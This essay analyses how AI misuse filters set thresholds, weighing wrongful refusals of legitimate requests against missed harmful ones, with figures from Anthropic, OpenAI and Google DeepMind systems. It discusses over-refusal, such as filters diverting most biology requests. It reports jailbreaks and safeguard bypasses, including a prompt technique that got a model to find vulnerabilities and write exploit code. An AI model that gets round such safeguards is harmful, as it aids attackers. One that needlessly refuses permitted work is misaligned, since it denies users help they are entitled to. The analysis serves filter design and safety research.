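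One reason was commercial, as the company's earlier system had refused 0.38% of real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its viability. Working in this order is also practical, because a miss rate can be measured only against a particular collection of attacks, and attackers keep inventing new ones, whereas ordinary chats change slowly enough for refusals to be counted. The ceiling didn't carry over exactly to production, where three systems calibrated at 0.1% on WildChat refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of traffic. One of them used two classifiers in sequence, and the researchers set the first the opposite way, so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks. They could do this because a flag there only sent the exchange to the second classifier.

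Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, cap the share of attacks that their filter misses at a chosen level. The filter is a general-purpose language model that reads an input and answers "block" or "allow". Many commercial models don't provide a score that a developer could threshold, so the researchers vary the filter's written instructions instead. They look for the instructions that block the fewest harmless inputs while keeping misses below the cap.

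In the simpler of their two methods, another model writes 20 candidate sets of instructions. The researchers test each set on labelled attacks that weren't used to write it and calculate an upper confidence limit for its miss rate, corrected for having tried 20 candidates. They keep the candidates whose upper limit is below the ceiling and choose the one that blocks the fewest harmless inputs. If none qualifies, the method returns nothing. The second method rewrites the instructions in rounds, using feedback from earlier tests, and restricts access to the test attacks so that reusing them doesn't invalidate the statistics.

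The guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, the true miss rate of the chosen instructions is no higher than the ceiling. This is hard to achieve with little data. One of the four datasets had 149 attacks for certification. By the paper's formula, a candidate in the simpler method had to miss no more than five of them (3.4%) to qualify under a 10% ceiling, and none did.

Whenever the methods returned an answer, the miss rate on fresh test data stayed within the ceiling. The researchers also repeated the second method on 50 random divisions of one dataset. It produced certified instructions 49 times under a 20% ceiling and 50 times under a 30% ceiling, and the measured miss rate was below the ceiling every time. The miss rate averaged 9% and 15% respectively, about half the ceiling in each case.

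That caution also led to many harmless texts being blocked. Under a 10% ceiling on missed prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), the newer of two judge models missed only 1% but blocked 22% of harmless texts. The older one missed 2% and blocked 42%. A company that screened all its traffic this way would soon lose many of its users, and the method doesn't prevent this because it sets no ceiling on how many harmless texts are blocked. Jawad and colleagues list joint control of both errors as an open problem.

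The guarantee also assumes that future attacks are independent draws from the same distribution as the certification examples, so it doesn't cover a change in the mix of attacks or an attacker who adapts. The older judge, with its strictest instructions, was tested against attackers who tried up to 100 variants of each attack, and it let at least one variant through for at most 7% of attacks. That is encouraging, but the test used 30 starting attacks, and the same instructions blocked 42% of harmless texts.

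Capping one error rate also makes it possible to compare filters by the other. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, studied filters built on Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question such as whether a prompt is harmful. They used 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. A single filter with a threshold of 0.5 let the protected model answer 2.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 10.8% of the safe ones. A tiered version, which also reviewed the answers to doubtful prompts, let through 5.6% of the harmful prompts and refused 4.0% of the safe ones. These figures alone don't show which design is better, because each design has the lower rate for one of the two errors.

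When Cognetti and Krishnamachari reset the single filter to refuse 4% of safe prompts as well, it let through 4.6% of harmful prompts, beating the tiered design as originally set. Retuning the tiered design at the same 4% lowered its figure to 3.9%. With the cap on refusals of safe prompts at 10%, the single filter let through 2.4% of harmful prompts and the tiered one 2.1%. Using the same cap for both filters makes it possible to compare them without putting a value on a refusal. But the ranking of two filters can change with the cap, so the choice of cap still matters.

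Thresholds chosen to refuse at most 10% of safe prompts in one part of the data refused 14% in the rest. The rest had only about 100 safe prompts, so chance could explain the gap, but Huang shows that a systematic bias pushes the same way. Training that maximises accuracy on one class while holding accuracy on the other at a set level favours classifiers that happened to do well on the training data. In simulations, classifiers that detected exactly 95% of the priority class in training detected, on average, less than 95% on new data. Designers who want to keep an error rate under a ceiling must therefore aim below it. FIDO builds in a margin by applying its limits to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval.

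### The price that a ceiling implies

Avoiding a stated price does not remove it. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, use the connection between the two approaches to solve problems with ceilings by solving problems with costs. The tool is the Lagrange multiplier, which turns a limit into a penalty. For a misuse filter, replace the ceiling with a penalty λ on wrongful refusals and minimise

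miss rate + λ × wrongful-refusal rate

This is the expected cost from the cost-based method on a different scale, and λ is the likelihood-ratio threshold. Rearranging the rule for that threshold gives

implied cost ratio = (1 − base rate) ÷ (base rate × likelihood ratio at the threshold)

In the worked example, a 0.1% ceiling on wrongful refusals puts the threshold at a score of 3.09, and the filter misses 54% of misuse. The likelihood ratio there is exp(3 × 3.09 − 4.5), or about 118. If 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, the implied cost ratio is 99,999 ÷ 118, which means that missing a harmful request is treated as about 850 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one.

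Out of a million requests, 10 are harmful. Raising the ceiling on wrongful refusals from 0.10% to 0.11% would add 100 wrongful refusals and catch about 0.11 more harmful requests, or one for every 850 to 900 extra refusals. A company that keeps its ceiling at 0.1% behaves as if catching one more harmful request were not worth that many wrongful refusals.

| Ceiling | Wrongful refusals | Missed misuse | Implied cost ratio, 1 in 100,000 harmful | Implied cost ratio, 1 in 1,000 harmful |
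|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals at 0.01% | 0.01% | 76% | 130 | 1.3 |
| Wrongful refusals at 0.1% | 0.1% | 54% | 850 | 8.5 |
| Wrongful refusals at 1% | 1% | 25% | 8,400 | 84 |
| Missed misuse at 10% | 4.3% | 10% | 52,000 | 520 |
| Missed misuse at 1% | 25% | 1% | 1,200,000 | 12,000 |

All five ceilings are round numbers that people could accept without comment, yet they imply estimates of the harm from misuse that differ by a factor of about 9,000. Someone can set a ceiling without knowing how common misuse is, but can't work out the implied harm from misuse without that base rate.

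Caps in real systems also imply how much worse one error is than the other. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) capped false alarms in AI classifiers that screen email. With Claude as the classifier, false alarms fell from 4.0% to 0.8% of legitimate emails, while missed attacks rose from 6.2% to 12.5% of malicious ones. If 2% of emails were malicious, the change would prevent about 314 false alarms in every 10,000 emails and let through about 13 more malicious emails. The change is worth making only if a missed attack is less than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm, which an IT department can judge for itself.

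The calculation for NIST's two rates requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. If both distributions are normal with equal spread, and an impostor makes 1 attempt in 1,000, the guidelines imply that one break-in is about as bad as 260,000 failed matches. At three seconds per failed match, that is around 217 hours of people's time. It seems defensible to treat a stranger getting into someone's accounts as equally bad, and NIST would probably accept that comparison.

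It is harder to say whether AI companies would accept their implied cost ratio. The best probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* let through about 1.4% of a stored set of attacks at the 0.1% ceiling, far fewer than the 54% in the example. Fitting two normal distributions to those rates gives a ratio of about 9,400 at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. This estimate is rough because the stored attacks aren't a fair sample of what real attackers will send.

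A ratio of 9,400 sounds small for a filter meant to stop weapons of mass destruction because it applies to an average missed request, and most of those lead to nothing. If, for illustration, one missed request in a million contributes to a disaster, the ratio equates one disaster with 9.4 billion refusals. At a minute each, those refusals add up to roughly 18,000 years, or a little over 200 lifetimes. Someone who expects such a disaster to kill thousands, and is willing to add up minutes in this way, should find the ceiling on refusals too strict and allow more of them, but should want fewer if they think the chance is one in a billion.

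A defender of ceilings can reply that nobody at the company ever said how many wrongful refusals they would accept to stop one more misuse. The ceiling may exist because customers would leave if refusals rose above it, or because the company thinks it owes its users a limit. The reply is fair, so the number implied by a ceiling is poor evidence of what anyone believes. It is still a useful check, because people can use it to see a trade they are refusing and may not have noticed.

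The reply is weaker when the technology changes. If the harmful scores in the worked example had a mean of 6 instead of 3, misses under the same 0.1% ceiling would fall from 54% to 0.18%, and the implied cost ratio would rise from 850 to about 58,000, although nobody had changed their mind about how bad misuse is. A company that held to 850 would use the improvement to reduce both errors, refusing 0.007% of harmless requests and missing 1.4% of misuse. It would tighten its ceiling as its filter improved, as NIST did when it cut its limit on false matches tenfold.

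## The view that a missed misuse outweighs many wrongful refusals

Neither a cost ratio nor a ceiling determines which error is worse. Some AI companies think a few kinds of misuse would be so destructive that a filter should refuse many harmless requests to catch one more harmful one. Anthropic has made the fullest public case for this view, and acted on it when it released Claude Fable 5.

### Fable 5's first three weeks

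Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the general public with misuse filters, and gave Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice.

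At launch, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned Fable 5's filters cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They fired in under 5% of sessions on average, but they diverted most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The filters on earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons.

This was a large increase from the 0.1% ceiling on wrongful refusals in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one counts sessions and the other conversations, and part of the increase came from covering more subjects. But in the worked example with two normal distributions, letting wrongful refusals rise from 0.1% to 4.3% raises the implied cost ratio from 850 to 52,000. Whoever makes a change that large must have a strong opinion about what a miss might lead to.

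Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. It had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to get around Fable 5's filters with prompts and have it identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained filter.

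The new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Anthropic said the technique had only given access to routine defensive work, so blocking it probably prevented little harm. Even so, the bypass had left every user without the model for nearly three weeks. Even a minor miss can alarm a government, which gives a company in that position a reason to avoid misses that has little to do with how dangerous they are.

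### The safety margin

Anthropic's diagrams arrange requests along a line from benign, through ambiguous, to harmful. Anthropic deliberately sets the filter's boundary before the ambiguous requests begin, among requests that are probably harmless, and calls the gap the safety margin. For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, which means a lower score threshold.

The margin guards against harmful requests that happen to look innocent and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the score of every harmful request in the worked example by 1. At the threshold of 2.27, the miss rate rises from 23% to 61%. If the company had set the threshold 1 point lower, it would miss only 23% of the disguised requests. But it would refuse 10% of harmless requests instead of 1.2%, whether or not anyone had found a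 jailbreak.

A weak jailbreak may therefore unblock only requests in the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this group. A more serious jailbreak would unblock one specific harmful behaviour, and the worst kind, a universal jailbreak, would unblock a range of them.

After the redeployment, Anthropic published the four classes into which its cybersecurity filters are meant to sort requests.

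| Class | Examples | What the filter is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | block everything |
| High-risk dual use | authorised break-in tests; writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
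| Benign | debugging; secure coding; installing patches; analysing logs | allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Prohibited requests help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic admits that some have honest uses but blocks them all because the potential harm is so high. High-risk dual-use requests are harder to judge because they are part of the daily work of security professionals. A penetration test imitates a real attack, and its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and whether the system's owner agreed. The text of a request may show neither, so an honest tester and an attacker can type the same words and get the same score. Better training on text therefore can't fully separate them.

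### Why Anthropic accepted the refusals

The argument starts from what the model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that, without safeguards, the model turned known flaws in Firefox into full working exploits in 88% of trials, against 9% for Opus 4.8. In another test, six biologists with PhDs each worked with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. In 16 hours they produced plans that expert graders thought would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one.

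Six teams are a small sample, but a model that can make up for missing expertise in a defensive project might also do so in an offensive one. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons was "low, but higher than for any previous model", but said this estimate was very uncertain.

Honest and dangerous requests in biology look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic expects skilled attackers to exploit this by presenting dangerous work as ordinary research. It chose to block almost all biology at launch because misuse there could "potentially be catastrophic".

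The two errors also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Anthropic can loosen a filter that proves too strict, and began to do so in August, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. A company that expects to learn more in the coming weeks therefore has a good reason to start strict, even if it thinks a looser filter would probably be fine.

Finally, Anthropic argues that the realistic alternative to a wide margin was no release, and that building more precise filters first would have delayed the model by "weeks or months". According to the system card, the company put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and left precision for later. OpenAI also stressed the harm of withholding a model when it limited its GPT-5.6 models to a preview at the government's request. It objected that making such a process the norm would keep the best tools from users and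 from people who defend computer systems.

The point about delay is a strong reason to launch, but it does little to help decide how wide the margin should be. A biologist whose requests all go to Opus 4.8 is no worse off than if Fable 5 had not been released, and most other people are better off. Suppose there are 200 million sessions and each is worth $1 more with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.8. Diverting 5% of them leaves a benefit of $190 million, diverting 1% leaves $198 million, and withholding the model leaves nothing. Even diverting half of them would leave $100 million. Justifying the $8 million lost by diverting 5% instead of 1% requires an estimate of how much danger the extra refusals remove.

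### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's filters also block many dual-use requests, but for somewhat different reasons. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that, in biology, OpenAI is less concerned about a single dangerous answer slipping through because it thinks an attacker would probably need repeated help, tailored to their problem, over many steps. It therefore uses refusals, blocks and account bans to try to hinder attackers throughout the process, and its monitor restricts help that would make dual-use laboratory work easier.

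Suppose, for example, that an attacker needs ten answers and the filter misses 20% of harmful requests. With one try at each answer, the attacker gets all ten about once in 10 million attempts. With five tries at each, the chance rises to about 2%. This assumes that the tries are independent, which makes the filter look more effective than it is, since an attacker who finds a wording that works will use it again. Friction therefore depends heavily on stopping people from retrying, which is the purpose of the bans.

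OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, its first model to reach that level. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. An attacker could build up to any of these through steps that would each be permissible, spread over several sessions or accounts.

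The monitor therefore uses a fast classifier to pick out everything on the topic and a slower reasoning model to decide which answers to block. For users without trusted access (looser filters for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked), it blocks large-scale searches for vulnerabilities and the building of exploits that chain several flaws together. OpenAI admits that account-level enforcement is coarse and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work. It described its goal for the earlier GPT-5.6 as making malicious use harder at scale while allowing everyday security work.

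SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, sent harmful and benign requests to the safeguarded versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. Misses therefore fell by 16.7 percentage points, while wrongful refusals rose by 3.7. If 1 request in 100,000 were harmful, that change would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than about 22,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. At 1 in 1,000, which may be nearer the truth for the narrow set of requests that resemble the test's, a miss would need to be only about 220 times as bad. OpenAI doesn't state how it weighs the two errors, but anyone who approves of the change on these figures is accepting a ratio of about this size.

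OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still rates the model Critical for cybersecurity and High, one level lower, for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Tests of this newer model also gave a good reason to use a sensitive separate filter. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when its biology filters were switched off. OpenAI corrected this after SecureBio reported it, and every version with the full safeguards switched on had refused throughout. Without the separate filter, a fault in the model's own training would have left those requests unblocked.

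### The break-even point

Whether a wider margin is worth its refusals depends on four quantities. It pays if

fall in the probability of disaster × harm of the disaster > extra refusals × cost of each refusal

with both sides covering the same period. Suppose a wider margin causes 10 million extra refusals at a cost of $1 each, and the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm. The refusals cost $10 million, so the margin has to lower the probability of the disaster by at least 1 in 100,000.

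That target seems easy to meet. If there were otherwise a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone would use the model to cause such a disaster, the wider margin would have to remove only 1% of the risk. Or suppose the 10 million extra refusals included 100 harmful requests that a narrower filter would have missed. The margin would break even if each of those requests had a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to the disaster. This is how a careful person can defend a filter even when nearly all of its extra refusals are wrong.

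The required fall is sensitive to the inputs, though. A hundred times as many refusals would raise it to 1 in 1,000. A cost of $100 per refusal, which is plausible for a scientist who loses an afternoon, would have the same effect, as would a disaster that did $10 billion of harm. A cyber intrusion that cost $10 billion would be one of OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios, but it would justify only a hundredth as many refusals as the trillion-dollar disaster. The case for a very wide margin is therefore stronger for pandemics than for most cyberattacks.

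Here too, a company should apply the test to each widening of the margin separately, not to the average. Suppose the first 5 million refusals lower the probability by 20 in a million and the next 5 million lower it by only 1 in a million. Together they prevent $21 million of expected harm at a cost of $10 million, but the second 5 million cost $5 million and prevent only $1 million of that harm, so the company should stop after the first 5 million.

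The filter also cannot reduce some of the risk. Anthropic cites US intelligence agencies' view that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes to support its case for biology safeguards. But it acknowledges in its system card that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unfiltered abilities, for example by stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). No safety margin in the filter would help against that, so the calculation should include only the danger from people who use the model through its normal interface.

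### What the model adds

A missed misuse matters only to the extent that the model makes harm more likely than other tools already do. If an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, blocking it prevents no harm. Critics of wide margins can cite Anthropic's own tests of the Amazon technique. The company found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

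Anthropic can reply that it already measures harm against what existing tools can do. It classes a vulnerability as high-risk only if other widely available models can't easily find it. Its draft scale for jailbreak severity gives the lowest rating to any technique that adds nothing to existing tools. In one of the scale's examples, a jailbreak that got a model to find the Log4Shell flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

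On this view, the fact that the Amazon technique exposed so little is evidence that the margin worked, since the bypass got into the margin and no further. That seems right, but it implies that most refusals inside the margin prevent no harm directly and are a kind of insurance. It also implies that there should be fewer of these refusals as other models catch up, because the harm they insure against is shrinking.

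When Fable 5's filter diverts a request to Opus 4.8, attackers and honest users alike still get whatever help Opus 4.8 will give, but lose the difference between the two models. A wide margin makes sense where that difference matters much more for doing harm than for ordinary work. The Firefox test suggests that the difference is large for writing exploits. It seems unlikely to matter much to an attacker in routine debugging, where the retrained filter added refusals.

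But a more capable model is a reason for a wider safety margin. Anthropic chose a wider one for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, because the new model was better at cybersecurity. Anthropic also improved the filters, so they still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

### Probabilities that nobody can check

No one can observe a 1-in-100,000 drop in the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If no disaster occurs, the margin may have prevented it or made no difference. A company could therefore defend almost any margin by naming a large enough harm, and outsiders could not prove it wrong.

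Defenders of the margin can answer that a company with a narrow margin also relies on a probability it can't check, since it assumes the danger is smaller. They can also point to parts of the chain that testers can measure. On one set of exploit-writing tasks, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns. Before launch, outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

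These results show that the filters are hard to beat, but not how much of that strength comes from the margin, which the break-even calculation needs. Anthropic could find out by running the same attacks against the same filter at several thresholds and publishing how many attacks succeed and how many harmless requests are refused at each. People would still have to guess how often a successful attack leads to a disaster, but they would no longer have to guess every step. Until then, the calculation supports having some margin against a trillion-dollar harm, but it is too imprecise to determine whether a margin should catch 1% of sessions or 5%.

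### Help that defenders lose

A filter that stops attackers from finding software flaws also stops defenders from finding and fixing them. A biology filter likewise turns away people who develop vaccines and treatments. Refusing these defenders affects the left-hand side of the break-even formula as well as the right, because slower defence makes a disaster more likely. Suppose a wider margin lowers the probability of disaster by 3 in 100,000 by hindering attackers and raises it by 2.5 in 100,000 by hindering defenders. The net fall is 0.5 in 100,000, half of what the example requires.

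Anthropic accepts the premise. Because of the security community's long-held view that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, it doesn't try to block all such work. For the more dangerous work, it created Mythos 5 to give vetted defenders a separate route. OpenAI likewise planned to open GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a trusted-access programme called Daybreak Blue.

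In one OpenAI test, the model has to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The objection nearly disappears for defenders inside the programme, but those outside it lose almost all of the model's help with this task.

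The objection is probably more serious in cybersecurity than in biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often get a fix to users within days, so each week of lost help leaves systems exposed. A new vaccine takes months at best, so a few weeks with a weaker model would make less difference to pandemic readiness. Because the potential harm is also larger in biology, a wide margin is easier to defend there, at least for a few weeks after a launch.

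## The view that wrongful refusals should weigh most because almost all traffic is benign

The biologists and security researchers who lose help because of a strict filter are only a small share of its honest users. Nearly everyone who sends a request to an AI model means no harm, so even a tiny wrongful-refusal rate affects many people. Some engineers conclude that a filter should almost never block ordinary requests, even if it misses more misuse as a result.

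### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A filter that wrongly refuses 0.38% of harmless requests would block about 380,000 of them a day, and one that wrongly refuses 0.05% would block about 50,000. Both refusal rates come from filters Anthropic has tested.

| Wrongful-refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Correct flags, if the filter catches all misuse | Correct flags, if it catches half |
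|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 380,000 | 1 in 381 (0.26%) | 1 in 761 (0.13%) |
| 0.05% | 50,000 | 1 in 51 (2%) | 1 in 101 (1%) |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 1 in 2 (50%) | 1 in 3 (33%) |

Catching more misuse hardly improves these shares, because there is so little misuse to catch. Most flags will be correct only if the wrongful-refusal rate is below the base rate of misuse, which here means refusing fewer than 1 harmless request in 100,000.

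When nearly all flags are wrong, they are also of little use for human review or for deciding whom to ban. If a person spent one minute checking each flag, the filter with the 0.38% rate would need about 800 full-time reviewers, compared with about 106 for the filter with the 0.05% rate. A company that banned users after a single flag would be wrong 380 times out of 381.

None of this proves that the threshold is badly set. At the worked example's cost ratio of 10,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm is enough to justify blocking a request. One in 381 flags is correct, so the average flagged request is well above that level, though the requests that only just get blocked may not be.

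### Google DeepMind's probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind needed one threshold for their cyberattack probes that would work for many kinds of prompt. They set it using a rule that favors leaving ordinary traffic alone.

They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, mostly short attack requests and ordinary short prompts, using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then tested them on material that deliberately differed from the training data, as real traffic would. The harmless test data included:

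- about 33,000 short prompts on coding
- 812 very long prompts, averaging over 900,000 tokens, made by attaching whole code repositories to ordinary coding questions
- security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked
- conversations about security that seem to be heading somewhere malicious but never get there.

The harmful test data included short attack requests, others buried in long code, and conversations that start innocently and escalate. Kramár and colleagues also created about 17,000 more prompts by applying known jailbreaks to the short requests, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as stories.

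The rule picks the threshold with the lowest weighted average of the error rates on a separate validation set. The weights are 50 for firing on ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for firing on a harmless security question. Kramár and colleagues explain that they want the probe almost never to fire on ordinary prompts but accept an occasional flag on a harmless security question. According to their table of datasets, though, the validation set held only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. If so, only the weights of 50 and 5 affected the threshold, and the weight of 2 affected only the final scores.

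An appendix reports results for only one alternative weighting, which they had used earlier in the project. It lowers the weight on misses from 5 to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The table compares the two weightings for the probe they selected for further experiments, and also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify each request.

| | Probe, misses weighted 5 | Probe, misses weighted 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
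|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Security questions | 6.7% | 2.0% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 11.5% | 1.6% | 19.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| Escalating conversations | 26.3% | 39.4% | 13.5% |
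| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 69.6% | 20.7% |

The probe does about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the prompts for which the probe's result was uncertain, fewer than 10% of the total, gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, although the error bars are wide. The figures for harmless security questions are also rough because they appear to come from a test set of only 149 questions, so 6.7% is probably ten wrongly flagged questions.

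Even with a weight of 50 on ordinary traffic, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If every flag led to a refusal, that would be 700,000 wrongful refusals a day on the illustrative traffic, nearly twice as many as at 0.38%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the test prompts were all about coding, which is closer to cyberattacks than most requests are. Still, a heavy weight does not guarantee a low rate the way a ceiling does. Kramár and colleagues sometimes measured results with hard limits on false positives, but found this too confusing because small changes could make the measure jump.

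They gave up the earlier weighting because it missed too many attacks. The numbers show what they paid for the change. On the illustrative traffic, raising the weight on misses from 1 to 5 adds about 490,000 wrongful flags a day. If all 1,000 harmful requests were like the short attacks, it would also catch about 81 more of them, or one for every 6,000 extra wrongful flags. If they were all like the rewritten attacks, it would catch about 270 more, or one for every 1,800. (The same weights also choose the best of 100 training runs, so the two columns may describe slightly different probes.)

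### What the weights do not mean

Weights of 50 for wrongful refusals and 5 for misses apply to error rates, not single errors, so they don't mean that refusing an honest user is ten times as bad as helping an attacker. On the illustrative traffic, one percentage point of wrongful refusals is a million requests a day, while one percentage point of misses is ten. Under these weights, the million refusals are ten times as bad as the ten misses, or as bad as 100 misses, so one miss is as bad as 10,000 refusals.

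These are the same figures as in the worked example, and the cost ratio again depends on the base rate. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the ratio would be only about 100. Kramár and colleagues say attacks are rare but don't give a number, so we can't tell from their weights how bad they think a miss is.

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the earlier weighting of 50 against 1 counts one missed attack as equal to about 2,000 wrongful flags. The change to 50 against 5 raised that number to 10,000. On the short attacks, the change added about 6,000 wrongful flags for each extra attack caught, which is worthwhile under the new weighting but not under the earlier one.

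NIST's older weights for speaker recognition give almost the same result, about 9.9 to 1, but with a cost ratio of only 10, because NIST assumed that targets were much more common.

Reading the weights this way removes much of the apparent conflict with people who think misses matter more. Someone can believe that one missed harmful request is as bad as 10,000 wrongful refusals and still put ten times as much weight on the wrongful-refusal rate. They would choose the same threshold as someone who started out wanting to protect ordinary users.

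The weight of 2 on harmless security questions is just as easy to misread. The low weight alone is no evidence that Google DeepMind cares less about defenders, because it could reflect how rare these questions are. If every wrongful refusal were equally bad, each kind of prompt should be weighted in proportion to how common it is. Weights of 2 for security questions that look like attacks and 50 for ordinary prompts would then be right if such questions made up about 4% of harmless prompts. If the true share were 1%, each refused security question would count about four times as heavily as a refused ordinary prompt. If it were 10%, each would count only about a third as much.

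### The 2025 Constitutional Classifiers

Wrongful refusals can make even a robust filter unusable, as an early Anthropic prototype shows. In work published in 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested a first prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They put robustness first, and none of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 hours or more of combined attempts. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which would be 44 million requests a day on the illustrative traffic. Sharma and colleagues called its refusal rates impractically high.

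For the second version, they gave the classifiers many more harmless examples and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. They also reset the thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible within limits on refusals: no more than 0.5 extra percentage points on longer WildChat conversations, 5% on single WildChat questions, and 5 extra percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals.

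Sharma and colleagues then tried 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. 86% succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was a net 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant. With the original, broader set of weapons topics, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. In a public trial in February 2025, no one beat the system for five days, and then one participant found a universal jailbreak.

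Cunningham and colleagues thought that the extra refusals and computing cost had limited the system's use. By December 2025 they had a version that flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a month-long trial. Paid attackers also found fewer serious vulnerabilities in it, 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for a system of the earlier design.

This history supports people who want very few wrongful refusals, since Anthropic reduced both refusals and vulnerabilities. But the new design was probably not the main reason refusals fell, because the earlier design refused only 0.073% of real traffic once its thresholds were reset on WildChat. The new design more clearly improved protection, at a similar refusal rate. The limit on acceptable refusals also depended on the model, since Anthropic accepted far more of them for Fable 5.

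### Whether refused users leave

People who want few refusals also argue that refused users lose trust in a product and leave it, perhaps for a model with weaker safeguards. If so, a wrongful refusal does more harm than withholding one answer, and the company can no longer see what the person does next.

The best measurement of what users do after a refusal comes from chat logs. A language model's answers are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to compare how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. Of 13 sets of conversations with enough data, seven showed a clear drop of 3 to 17 percentage points after a refusal, and the other six showed no clear effect.

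The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drop was 13.4 points in a later release and 9.8 in the one after that. Comparing refused with answered users without adjustment can greatly exaggerate the effect. For Koala-13b, an older open model, the raw gap was 21 points but the adjusted gap was about 3, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the answer. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, refused users seemed if anything more likely to continue, and 78% of their non-empty replies repeated or escalated the refused request.

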